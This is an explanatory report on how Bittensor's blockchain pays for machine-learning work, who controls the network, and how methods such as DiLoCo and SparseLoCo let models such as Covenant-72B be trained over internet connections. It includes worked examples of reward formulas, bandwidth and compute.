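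| Scoring by loss (Gauntlet) | The update improved the model on sampled text | About 1% in the example above | Pre-training of Covenant-72B |

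## How Bittensor rewards machine-learning work and who controls it

Templar's Gauntlet system scores training updates, and Bittensor's blockchain turns the scores into payments by the same rule it uses on all 128 subnets. Each subnet has room for a combined 256 miners, who do the work, and validators, who score it. The subnet's owner sets the task and the scoring method. A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, so people can buy influence over miners' pay.

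### From scores to pay

The blockchain settles payments in rounds, normally of 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes. Each validator's scores for all the miners add up to 1. If Sᵢ is validator i's share of the stake and Wᵢⱼ is its score for miner j, the rule in Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* works like this:

capⱼ = the highest score w for which the validators with Wᵢⱼ ≥ w hold at least half the stake

Rⱼ = Σᵢ Sᵢ × min(Wᵢⱼ, capⱼ)

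miner j's share of miners' pay = Rⱼ / (sum of R over all miners)

A score therefore counts only up to the level that validators with a majority of the stake support. Suppose a subnet has three validators and two miners, and validator C secretly owns miner 2:

| Validator | Share of stake | Score for miner 1 | Score for miner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |

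Only A gives miner 1 as much as 0.7, but A and B both give it at least 0.6, and together they hold 75% of the stake. The cap for miner 1 is therefore 0.6. Only C gives miner 2 more than 0.4, so its cap is 0.4, which B and C support with 60% of the stake. This gives:

R₁ = 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.45

R₂ = 0.40 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.36

Miner 2 gets 44% of the miners' pay. Without the cap, it would have got 51%. If C had given honest scores of 0.65 and 0.35, Miner 2 would have got 34%, so cheating still raises its share by 10 percentage points.

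Validators' pay is supposed to make up for this. A validator earns a share of each miner's success, in proportion to its stake multiplied by its capped score for that miner. C gave miner 1 nothing, so C's share of validators' pay eventually falls from 26% to 12%. Miners and validators normally receive equal amounts in total, so the 14 points C loses in validators' pay outweigh the 10 it gains in miners' pay. The loss is gradual because the shares follow a running average, which typically moves a tenth of the way to its new value each round.

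The calculation changes if most of C's stake belongs to other people. Token holders can stake with a validator, which keeps a commission and passes on the rest of the rewards. If C keeps a tenth of the rewards, it loses only 1.4 points by cheating and still gains 10. Its stakers bear the rest of the loss, unless they notice and move their tokens.

The rule also depends on honest people holding most of the stake. If C held 55% and gave the same scores, the cap would be 0 for miner 1 and 1 for miner 2, and miner 2 would get everything. Even an honest majority has less protection when scoring is subjective. In Bittensor's simulations, honest participants with 60% of the stake kept their position if they did at least 60% of the useful work and validators scored consistently. When scores typically varied by 40% around the average, honest participants had to do at least 73% of the work.

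### How subnets compete for new tokens

Bittensor's main token is TAO. The network created one TAO every 12 seconds until 14 December 2025, when the first halving cut the rate to about 3,600 a day. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how much of the new TAO each subnet got. Since then, every subnet has had its own token, which people buy with TAO from an automated pool.

The price depends on how much TAO and how many subnet tokens the pool holds. In the simplest version, a pool with 1,000 TAO and 50,000 subnet tokens has a price of 0.02 TAO per token. Each trade keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so a buyer who adds 100 TAO receives about 4,545 subnet tokens and raises the price by 21%. Selling those tokens back would lower the price again.

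Each subnet creates up to one of its own tokens per block to reward participants. By default, 41% go to miners, 41% to validators and their stakers, and 18% to the subnet's owner, according to Bittensor's *Emissions*. Since October 2026, owners have been able to change this split once a week. They can take up to a third but must leave at least a third for miners. To pay for electricity, miners have to sell their subnet tokens for TAO, and the TAO for dollars. The network's new TAO goes into the pools, where it helps pay for the sales of subnet tokens. The halving therefore reduced the new TAO available to pay for miners' tokens, but not the number of tokens they received. Gaspar, in *State of Bittensor*, expects the first halvings of the subnet tokens themselves in 2027.

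Bittensor first divided TAO among its subnets according to the prices of their tokens. From November 2025 it used the net amount of TAO that people were staking on each subnet, and since July 2026 it has used prices again, with adjustments. The idea is that investors will support the subnets that do valuable work.

Prices also respond to the emission itself. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, whose author co-owns a project on Bittensor, reports that tokens of the smallest third of subnets outperformed those of the largest third by an average of 1.01 percentage points a day. The paper attributes this gap to participants putting new TAO back into the pools, where a given amount moves the price of a small pool most. If so, halving the emission should halve the gap, which did fall from 1.17 points to 0.51 after December 2025. Investors could have kept little of the profit, since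 trading costs would have wiped it out for anyone investing $100,000. A rising token price is therefore weak evidence that anyone values the subnet's work.

### Copied scores and unpaid miners

Testing miners takes time and computing power. Where scores are public, a lazy validator can skip the tests and submit the previous round's consensus as its own scores. It may earn more than an honest validator whose measurements are noisy, because the cap does not reduce scores that match the consensus.

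Bittensor has two remedies, which subnet owners can switch on. With "commit-reveal", validators submit scores that nobody can read until later, so a copier has only old scores to work from. With "liquid alpha", how fast a validator's share in a miner grows depends on how its score for that miner compares with the consensus. Bittensor's *Consensus-based Weights* presents both as ways to help validators who find good new miners early. They work best where the ranking keeps changing, because if the same miners stay on top for weeks, a copier can do nearly as well with old scores as with new ones.

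Lui and Sun propose paying validators more for agreeing with the consensus, partly to discourage copying. This seems likely to encourage copying instead, since a validator who copies agrees with the consensus almost perfectly.

Miners can tune their work to the test. If validators keep asking a chatbot the same questions, a miner can store good answers and give real users a worse model. In *Bittensor Ecosystem Deep Dive*, kollab3 estimates that miners need only weeks to game a loose benchmark, and says Chutes, a subnet that runs AI models for customers, has a better one because it measures performance on real requests. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), the design for another training subnet, has validators monitor randomly chosen miners who don't know when they are being watched. It also pays a fixed amount for each piece of work processed, to remove the incentive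 to manipulate speed between checks.

Subnet owners have also exploited the reward system. While Bittensor allocated TAO to subnets according to staking flows, miners who sold their rewards reduced their subnet's share, so an owner could do better by not paying them. On 16 April 2026, according to Gaspar, 67 of the 128 subnets were burning at least 99% of the rewards meant for miners, and only 20 were burning none. Since more than half of the subnets were paying miners almost nothing, the number of subnets is a poor measure of how much hardware the network attracts.

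Taostats' *Tao Emission* dates the fix to 27 July 2026. The network now multiplies each subnet's claim by the fraction of miners' rewards that it does not burn, so a subnet that burns 99% keeps a hundredth of its claim. It then applies a second formula, which favours the strongest subnets:

fraction kept = 1 / (1 + (θ / adjusted share)³)

By default, θ is the adjusted share of the 32nd-ranked subnet. A subnet with that share keeps half its claim, one with twice the share keeps 89%, and one with half the share keeps 11%. The network then scales up the reduced claims so that they add to the full emission. This makes it harder to sustain a subnet that few people want on emission, but the network still measures demand mainly by a token price.

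### Who holds the stake

Lui and Sun studied 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. Both work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. On the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake, which is enough to set every miner's pay.

The 90% figure exaggerates the inequality somewhat, because most of the wallets belonged to miners, who are there to work and may stake little. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%. A wallet also doesn't always represent one person, since an exchange can hold thousands of customers' tokens in a single wallet.

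The paper's best-known finding is that stake predicts miners' pay much better than performance does. The correlation with reward was between 0.5 and 0.8 for stake, but only 0.1 to 0.3 for performance. However, the paper measured performance using trust, which Bittensor defines as the fraction of a miner's score that remains after the cap is applied. Bittensor has since stopped calculating it. Trust measures how much validators agree about a miner and is a poor measure of quality. If all validators give a mediocre miner the same low score, that miner has perfect trust and, appropriately, low pay. The paper's evidence that stake is concentrated is therefore much stronger than its evidence that good work goes unrewarded.

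The study ends the day before the introduction of subnet tokens, which changed how influence is divided. On each subnet, its own tokens now count in full toward influence, while TAO staked on "root", a pool not tied to any one subnet, counts at 18% of its amount. In May 2026 about half of all TAO was on root and 21% was on subnets. Gaspar lists the exchange Kraken as the second-largest validator on root, and finds that on many subnets the top 20 to 50 holders own most of the circulating tokens. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the earlier study, but they give no sign that control has spread widely.

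### Customers' payments and new tokens

Bittensor earns more from customers than Akash does, and spends far more to attract suppliers. Gaspar, who works for the crypto broker FalconX and says he stands to benefit from interest in Bittensor, puts the network's revenue in May 2026 at more than $17 million a year. Akash was earning about $1 million a year at the start of 2026. Gaspar's figures imply a price of about $279 per TAO, at which Bittensor's emission was worth $1 million a day, or $366 million a year. That is more than $20 worth of new TAO for every dollar that customers paid.

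Estimates of revenue differ widely because customers usually pay outside the blockchain. MEXC notes that the ledger records token transfers but not customers' requests to AI services. DefiLlama counted $481,708 in fees over 30 days in June, which would be about $5.9 million a year. At that rate, emission at May's price was worth more than 60 times revenue. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor Just Earned $43M in Real AI Revenue* (2026) reports a total that is hard to reconcile with other estimates. Even if all $43 million had come in a single quarter, a quarter's emission would have been worth about twice as much.

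The market value of participants' rewards was higher still. At the start of May, buying one token from every subnet cost 1.40 TAO in total. If each subnet paid out one token per block, the rewards came to about 10,000 TAO a day, or $2.8 million, including any that the subnets burned. Participants could not have sold that many tokens at those prices, because only four subnets had pools deep enough for $1 million of trading to move the price by 2% or less. Unless new buyers keep arriving, the TAO that the network adds is a better guide than market value to how much it can keep paying.

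Chutes and Lium were also spending most or all of their revenue on buying back their own tokens, which increased the flow of TAO into their pools and therefore their share of new TAO. MEXC attributes Chutes' low prices to subsidies and reports that Chutes was receiving 14.4% of all new TAO in March. At May's price, that share would be worth about $145,000 a day, or three times what Gaspar estimates customers were paying the whole network.

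Supporters compare the subsidy to the years of losses that investors fund at an AI start-up. It is large enough to attract hardware. If miners could convert 41% of the TAO emission to cash, they could rent about 8,600 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour. But the network divides the subsidy among more than a hundred unrelated tasks, many of which don't involve training a model. The subsidy's dollar value also rises and falls with the price of TAO.

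### Who can change or stop the network

Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). The Opentensor Foundation, which grew out of the early team, controls it. Anyone may mine, but two of the three members of a group called the Triumvirate must sign any change to the blockchain's rules. Bittensor's roadmap describes the Triumvirate's members as trusted developers whom the Foundation appointed. Large validators once voted in a "senate", but Bittensor's *Governance* says that developers have removed it and that there is no voting on the blockchain today.

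In July 2024, the Foundation showed that it could halt the network on its own. Thieves had slipped malicious code into a version of Bittensor's software package, which exposed users' keys, and had emptied some of their wallets, taking TAO worth about $8 million. The Foundation put the blockchain into a safe mode that stopped all transactions. This kept the thieves from taking more but also froze everyone else's tokens.

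On 9 April 2026 Covenant AI, the network's most prominent builder, announced that it was leaving, citing that control as its reason. It ran three of the 15 largest subnets, including Templar, which had just become the third largest because of its Covenant-72B training run. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, who had once worked for the Foundation, said Bittensor's governance contradicted its commitment to decentralisation. According to Unchained, he accused Steeves of effectively controlling the Triumvirate, making changes on his own, suspending emission to Covenant's subnets and selling large amounts of TAO to put financial pressure on the company.

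Steeves denied this, saying he had no special privileges and that his token sales were ordinary market activity, according to TodayOnChain's *Covenant AI Leaves Bittensor Amid Decentralization Concerns, TAO Drops 18%*. Gaspar writes that Steeves dispelled many of the allegations, and adds that AI had written Covenant's statement, which could cast doubt on Covenant's motives. AI authorship has no bearing on whether the statement was true. Steeves also suggested that Covenant wanted to use Templar's success to raise money for its own venture. That may also be right, since a company can have both a real grievance and a commercial reason to leave.

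Bittensor's own documents support the general complaint, because they confirm that three keyholders from one foundation control changes to the rules. They don't show that Steeves directs those keyholders. The documents also describe a setting that cuts off a subnet's share of new TAO. This means that what Dare alleged is technically possible, but it isn't evidence that Steeves did it.

Covenant sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million, according to Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*. TAO fell from around $338 to a low near $253, a loss of nearly $900 million in market value according to The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder*. That is almost 90 times the value of Covenant's sale, so most of the fall reflected other people's loss of confidence. Covenant's subnet tokens dropped by as much as 40% almost immediately. Astrid Intelligence,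 a listed company that invests in Bittensor, rejected negative interpretations of the episode in a statement carried by Alliance News' *Astrid Intelligence positive despite Bittensor volatility* (2026).

Anyone planning a long training run on Bittensor faces two risks. Miners' pay can lose a quarter of its value overnight because of a dispute they have no part in, and the company coordinating the run can sell its tokens and leave. Nous Research left before Covenant did. Gaspar notes that a departing company would also find it hard to take its miners along, because many of them may be anonymous.

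Steeves responded in May with a plan that would let a subnet's committed token holders take it over from its owner. According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, takeovers would start only after a further transaction using the Triumvirate's powers. A week before Covenant left, the Foundation had transferred nine of Bittensor's main code repositories to a new organisation, Latent 11. Bittensor presented the transfer as decentralisation, but BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) argues that it gives one group control of the network's only client software.

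The Foundation has promised to share its power. It plans to let other organisations run the computers that maintain the blockchain, to make the chain "harder to shut down", according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*. New rules for approving changes are also due before the end of 2026. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), a change would still need two of the three Triumvirate votes. It would then take effect unless a panel of up to 32 large validators and subnet owners cancelled it with 51% of the vote within a day or two.

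Bittensor's *Releases*, which runs to October 2026 and lists upcoming versions, does not include the new system. Even after the system launches, the panel will not provide a check on the Triumvirate until the panel's seats are filled.

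## How one model can be trained over ordinary internet connections

The usual way to spread a training run over many machines is data-parallel training, in which each machine holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. Each machine calculates a gradient, which contains one proposed change for every parameter. The machines then average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical.

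No machine can start the next step until it has the average, so slow connections leave the chips idle. Consider a model with 72 billion parameters, the size of Covenant-72B. If each participant uploads a full update at 100 megabits a second, with 32 bits per number, the upload takes:

72 × 10⁹ × 32 bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 23,040 seconds, or 6.4 hours

Training this model on 1.1 trillion text tokens, at about 8 million per step, takes roughly 140,000 steps, so the uploads alone would take a century. Epoch AI did a similar calculation for a model with 671 billion parameters and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, and got 5,000 years.

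### Many local steps between exchanges

DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each participant train alone for many steps before exchanging anything. A participant can be a single server or a whole data centre, as long as its own chips have fast connections to each other. All participants start a round with the same model. Each trains its copy on different text for, say, 30 steps, then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The participants average these changes and apply the average to the model they started from.

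Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and two participants end the round with 0.90 and 0.94. The movements are −0.10 and −0.06, which average −0.08, so in the simplest version both continue from 0.92. DiLoCo also adds momentum, meaning it repeats part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in one direction moves faster.

Momentum makes a large difference to DiLoCo. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) trained 512-million-parameter models across eight participants. Ordinary data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.69 (lower is better), compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.87 for DiLoCo without momentum.

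The copies drift apart between exchanges because they learn from different text. Charles, Teston and colleagues tested intervals of 1 to 300 steps between exchanges in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Exchanging after every step gave the worst results, but among the other intervals, longer ones led to higher loss. The increase was smaller for larger models, which helps because their updates take longest to send.

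With an exchange every 30 steps, the 6.4-hour upload averages about 13 minutes per step. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips computes a step of Covenant-72B's training in about 40 seconds, so it would still spend most of its time waiting for the upload.

### Smaller updates

Each number in an update can be sent with fewer than 32 bits. INTELLECT-1 used 8, which made its updates a quarter of the size. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09%. At 2 bits, the loss rose by 32% and the model failed most of its tests.

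In SparseLoCo, Sarfi and colleagues' method, each participant sends only its largest changes to the model's parameters. It stores the rest and adds them to its changes in the next round. For example, if the changes to three parameters are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the participant may send only one, it sends 0.9 and stores the other two. If the next round's changes are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the totals are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2, so it sends 0.7. (The real method also shrinks the stored values by 5% each round.) Small changes that are consistently in the same direction therefore add up and are eventually sent.

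The store also collects rounding errors, which probably explains why SparseLoCo works with 2 bits and Google's version does not. Sarfi and colleagues saw no difference in loss between 2 bits and 32, but 1 bit was far too few.

In the researchers' tests, sending 3.12% of the values gave a loss of 2.70, lower than DiLoCo's loss when sending everything. They think this is because the store acts as momentum by keeping changes from earlier rounds. A participant that sends everything has nothing left to store, so it loses this benefit. The choice of values also matters, since the loss was 2.98 when participants sent a random 3.12%.

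Covenant-72B's participants sent even less, 64 of every 4,096 values, or 1.56%. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to give its position among the 4,096. *Covenant-72B* reports a compression of more than 146 times without stating how many bits per number it started from, but the arithmetic settles it:

compression = (4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × (2 + 12)) = 146

The 146-fold compression is therefore measured against 32-bit numbers. Many training programs exchange 16-bit numbers, and against those the compression would be 73-fold. The 6.4-hour example also uses 32-bit numbers, so the full 146-fold compression applies and cuts the upload to under three minutes.

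| What each participant uploads | Size | Upload at 100 megabits a second | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 32-bit update after every step | 288 GB | 6.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Full 32-bit update every 30 steps | 288 GB | 6.4 hours | 13 minutes |
| 8-bit update every 30 steps | 72 GB | 1.6 hours | 3.2 minutes |
| 4-bit update every 30 steps | 36 GB | 48 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 1.56% of values at 2 bits, every 30 steps | 2 GB | 2.6 minutes | 5 seconds |

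Over the whole run, the uploads would take eight or nine days instead of a century.

Downloading updates is harder than uploading them. In Covenant-72B's design, participants post their updates to online storage and download everyone else's. With 20 participants, each downloads 19 updates, or about 37 GB, which takes 50 minutes at 100 megabits a second and 10 minutes at 500.

*Covenant-72B* reports an average of 70 seconds for the entire exchange, on connections that stayed within 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the upload alone should take more than two minutes. The reported time would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes a second, which are eight times as large. In that case the participants had data-centre connections, and the run is weaker evidence of what an ordinary connection can handle.

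Each participant's downloads also grow as more participants join. At around 150 participants, each would download as much data as one full uncompressed update. A central server could add up the updates and send everyone the total, but then the whole run would depend on that server.

### Computing while the data travels

Participants can also keep training while they exchange data. Streaming DiLoCo, another Google method from 2025, divides the parameters into groups and exchanges one group at a time. The total amount of data stays the same but is spread out over time. Each group arrives slightly out of date, which does little harm if the delay is short. Sarfi and colleagues combined this with SparseLoCo on a model with 1 billion parameters. With three groups, the peak load on the connection fell by two-thirds and the final loss was the same.

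The connection speed needed then depends on how long each training step takes. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres. With one-second steps, keeping the chips computing 95% of the time took 198 gigabits a second with ordinary training and 0.84 with their method using 4-bit updates. With five-second steps, their method needed only 0.17, which a good home connection can provide. Slower chips take longer over each step, so they can use slower connections, though the run takes longer.

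Larger models need faster connections. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, a 405-billion-parameter model trained using DiLoCo, with an exchange every 300 steps, needed 0.7 gigabits a second to keep its chips busy half the time and 13.3 gigabits a second to keep them busy 95% of the time. SparseLoCo's compression would reduce these figures a lot, but nobody has published a training run of that size that uses it.

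### Drop-outs and mixed hardware

The original DiLoCo still makes every participant wait for slow or failed ones at the end of each round. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes the wait. Participants keep training while a central program collects updates from whichever of them are ready, gives more weight to updates from those that have processed more text, and sends back the result.

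Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this on two kinds of Google chip, with the slowest participants 18% behind the fastest and some random variation in speed. When the program waited for every participant, 84% of the available time went into useful work. Without waiting, that rose to 100%, but the model's average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tests and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tests. Waiting briefly for slower participants raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0 while still keeping the chips busy.

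They also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With the chips divided among eight participants, they still spent 88% of their time on useful work. Conventional training managed 58%, even when it could continue on the remaining chips after each failure.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also tried the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2–5 gigabits a second. The training ran more than 20 times faster than conventional training would have over the same connections. But Google ran the whole system, including the central program, so this was distributed training and Google did not need to guard against cheats.

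*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, handles delays and failures by letting the participants' models stay approximately equal instead of forcing them to match exactly after every round. In tests on models of up to about a billion parameters, chips spent much more of their time computing than with DiLoCo, and the models learned about as well.

Covenant-72B was trained with spare participants to cover for those who dropped out. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the network used 16.9 of those updates, with a maximum of 20. When too few took part, each training step covered less text. At one point the developers had to extend the training schedule by 13,500 steps to reach their target.

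Replacing a participant also takes time. A newcomer has to download the current model. With 72 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the model is 144 GB, which takes 3.2 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. Decoupled DiLoCo also sends newcomers the running averages used to calculate the next changes to the model. That would triple the download time to 9.6 hours, enough for the other participants to complete more than 25 of Covenant-72B's rounds.

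### Splitting the model across machines

In all these methods, each participant has to hold the whole model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which covers the parameter itself, its gradient, the running averages and a more precise copy of the parameter. A 72-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.15 terabytes, the combined memory of 48 gaming cards with 24 GB each. SparseLoCo needs more memory still, to store unsent changes.

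Covenant-72B's developers expected each participant to have at least eight B200 GPUs. Even then, they saved GPU memory by moving data between the GPUs and the server's ordinary memory. While the model trains, the GPUs hold the running averages and the store is kept in ordinary memory. The two are swapped during an exchange.

Owners of smaller machines can split a language model's layers between them. Each layer works on the output of the one before. In SWARM, a 2023 method by Ryabinin and others, one machine runs the first few layers and passes the results, called activations, to a machine that runs the next few. After the last layer, the machines pass corrections back in reverse order.

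*Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), an essay for the company Pluralis, argues that this makes it possible to train large models on consumer hardware. A single layer of Llama 3 70B takes about 2 GB of memory at 16 bits. Training that layer would take about 14 GB, at 16 bytes per parameter, which fits on a 24 GB card. Long also cites SWARM, which trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model over 200-megabit-per-second connections at roughly half the normal speed.

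Splitting a model across machines becomes more efficient as the model grows. If the layers become twice as wide, each machine sends twice as many numbers for every token but does about four times as much arithmetic, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. Ryabinin and others call this relationship the square-cube law.

But the machines have to send activations for every text token, whereas a DiLoCo update stays the same size however much text the participant has processed. Covenant-72B's layers pass on 8,192 numbers per text token. If each number takes 16 bits, a 100-megabit-per-second connection could carry about 760 text tokens a second, while each participant in the real run processed nearly 10,000. Pluralis has since found a way to shrink activations up to 100-fold by restricting them to combinations of a limited set of patterns, which would raise the connection's capacity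 to up to about 76,000 text tokens a second. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis has used the method to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

Losing a machine is also more disruptive when the model is split across machines. If the only machine holding a group of layers goes offline, training stops and the network loses the latest version of those layers. SWARM therefore assigns each group to several machines and sends work to whichever are available, so the network needs spare memory as well as spare computing power.

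### The cost of more participants

Each participant contributes less to the final model as more of them train separately. Epoch AI, drawing on the results of Charles and colleagues, estimates that a run with eight participants needs about 1.5 times as much computing power as a run with one to produce an equally good model.

This penalty depends on the size of the model. With eight participants, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than that of ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. Charles and colleagues found that loss falls in proportion to the model's size raised to the power −0.095. Compute grows with the square of the size if the amount of text grows at the same rate, which gives:

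extra compute factor ≈ (DiLoCo's loss ÷ ordinary loss)^(2 ÷ 0.095)

By this formula, eight participants need about 2.2 times as much compute for the smallest model but only 1.25 times as much for the 2.4-billion-parameter one. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 may therefore be too high for large models. With two participants, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

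It is much less clear what happens with thousands of participants. Epoch AI assumes that every eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5:

extra compute factor = 1.5^(log₈ participants)

By Epoch AI's formula, training with 10,000 participants takes about six times as much compute as ordinary training. Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate, and Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight participants. Sarfi and colleagues tested up to 32, using models of 512 million parameters and an exchange every 50 steps. SparseLoCo's best loss was 2.78 with eight participants and 2.88 with 32, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training. If the relation between loss and compute is about the same for these models, SparseLoCo needs roughly twice as much compute with eight participants and four times as much with 32. Epoch AI's formula predicts only twice as much for 32. A larger model would probably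 need less extra compute, but nobody has shown how much less.

Training uses hardware less efficiently as the number of separate participants grows, however many chips each has. Twenty data centres with 500 GPUs each would therefore make better use of their hardware than 10,000 people with one GPU each. The methods that make training over the internet possible still favour large owners.

### Why reinforcement learning suits scattered machines

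After pre-training, developers often improve a model through reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question many times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating answers, which is inference and doesn't require machines to exchange data.

An answer of 10,000 text tokens is about 40 kilobytes, so a home connection can upload it almost instantly. The machine needs only enough memory to run the model, which is about 64 GB for a model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits, compared with more than 500 GB to train it. A slow machine produces fewer answers, and if a machine drops out, the network loses only that machine's unfinished answers.

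The machines have to download new versions of the model as it improves. At 100 megabits a second, a 64 GB version takes 85 minutes. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets machines keep working during the download because it accepts answers from an older version, often two to five updates behind. If the limit is five updates, a machine with this connection can keep up as long as new versions come about 17 minutes apart or more.

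Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2. According to Epoch AI, the outsiders who generated the model's answers supplied four times as much computing power as the machines that updated the model. This was partly because the model could learn nothing from comparing answers with the same score, so the developers threw out every group whose answers all scored the same and needed more answers.

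But reinforcement learning needs a pre-trained model. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger run that also used asynchronous reinforcement learning.

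## Which models open networks have trained

Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, is the largest language model that an open group of strangers has pre-trained over the internet. It scores about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Teutonic-I, a much smaller model from the same Bittensor subnet, beat Covenant-72B on ten of eleven tests in August 2026. But Teutonic-I may have had a head start, because its design closely matches a model that Alibaba had already trained.

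### Volunteers and approved participants

Volunteers trained models together before any network paid participants in crypto tokens. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a community that used consumer hardware to finish a run in 22 days. The same run would have taken more than three months on a server with eight V100s, which are two generations older than the H100. Even at peak speed, such a server does only about 8 × 10^21 FLOP in three months.

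Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Up to 14 participants trained it at once, each with eight H100s. Prime Intellect had approved all of them, so it didn't need a blockchain to recruit strangers or punish cheats. According to *Covenant-72B*, the participants in INTELLECT-1 trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so their GPUs were computing 82% of the time.

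The finished model scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects where random guessing would score 25%. Meta's Llama 2 7B, which is smaller but was trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7%.

Nous Research's Consilience run also accepted only approved participants. It trained a 40-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion text tokens, using about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1. But the version that Covenant AI tested did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests compared, and its 24.2% on MMLU was no better than guessing. According to the model card for *Covenant-72B*, K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on an ordinary cluster, had reached 50% on MMLU after 420 billion text tokens. K2 had by then used a little over half as much compute as Consilience.

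These scores show that a large FLOP total doesn't guarantee a capable model. They aren't enough to identify what went wrong with Consilience, because it used a different training method and different text from the other models.

### INTELLECT-2 and the return to one cluster

The outsiders who generated answers for INTELLECT-2 were helping to train a model that already had its general knowledge. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that outsiders can help improve an existing model, but it provides little evidence about whether they can train one from scratch.

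Prime Intellect returned to one central cluster for INTELLECT-3, even though asynchronous reinforcement learning suits scattered machines well. It probably did so because a cluster was easier. A company that controls all its machines doesn't have to check strangers' answers or wait for home connections to download each new version of the model. Prime Intellect also resells computing power, so it was better placed than most to find a cluster.

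If so, one of the companies most experienced in training over the internet didn't think it was worth the trouble for its larger model. A group that couldn't rent a cluster without attracting attention might choose differently.

### Pluralis-8B and consumer GPUs

Most of these runs needed data-centre servers. The main exception is Pluralis-8B, which the company Pluralis pre-trained mostly on consumer GPUs. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributors' machines took part over 40 days. The model has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion text tokens, which comes to about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half of INTELLECT-1's total. An earlier public run, in 2025, used the same general approach for a model with 7.5 billion parameters.

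Pluralis divided the model's layers into seven groups and, as in SWARM, gave each group to several machines. Faster machines got more of the work. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the training.

A new machine's work did not count for its first 500 training steps. For the first 400 it only received the latest parameters, and for the next 100 it processed text without affecting other machines' copies of the model. A GPU lent only briefly might therefore contribute nothing. In tests on models with about 1 billion parameters, training still worked when some machines were ten times as fast as others, but it worked less well when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the regular averaging of parameters.

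The pool was smaller than 330 machines might suggest. It processed about 170,000 text tokens a second, or 4.2 for every trillion operations a second of nominal capacity. The nominal capacity was therefore:

170,000 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 40,000 trillion operations a second

That is about the peak output of 40 H100s, or five standard servers. Relative to its capacity, the pool did 63% as much training as a centralised H100 system would have, and the model's loss stayed close to that of a centralised reference run.

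Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless but concede that it "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Contributors had to go through a gatekeeper program, which checked their software, assigned them to a group of layers and limited how fast newcomers could join. Only Pluralis's machines averaged the parameters, because an unreliable contributor could have disrupted that step. The participants' machines tracked the run in a shared database, without a blockchain.

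The design is meant to prevent anyone from holding the whole model. No contributor did, but Pluralis's machines regularly saved copies of the layers to cloud storage, so Pluralis could evidently have assembled the whole model.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI began its largest run on 12 September 2025 and published a paper on it in March 2026. Anyone could join without approval, but Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* warned that participants needed at least eight B200 GPUs, or equivalent hardware, to be competitive.

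An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, so about 135 B200s were training the model at any time, or somewhat more where participants had larger machines. At peak speed, 135 B200s match about 300 H100s.

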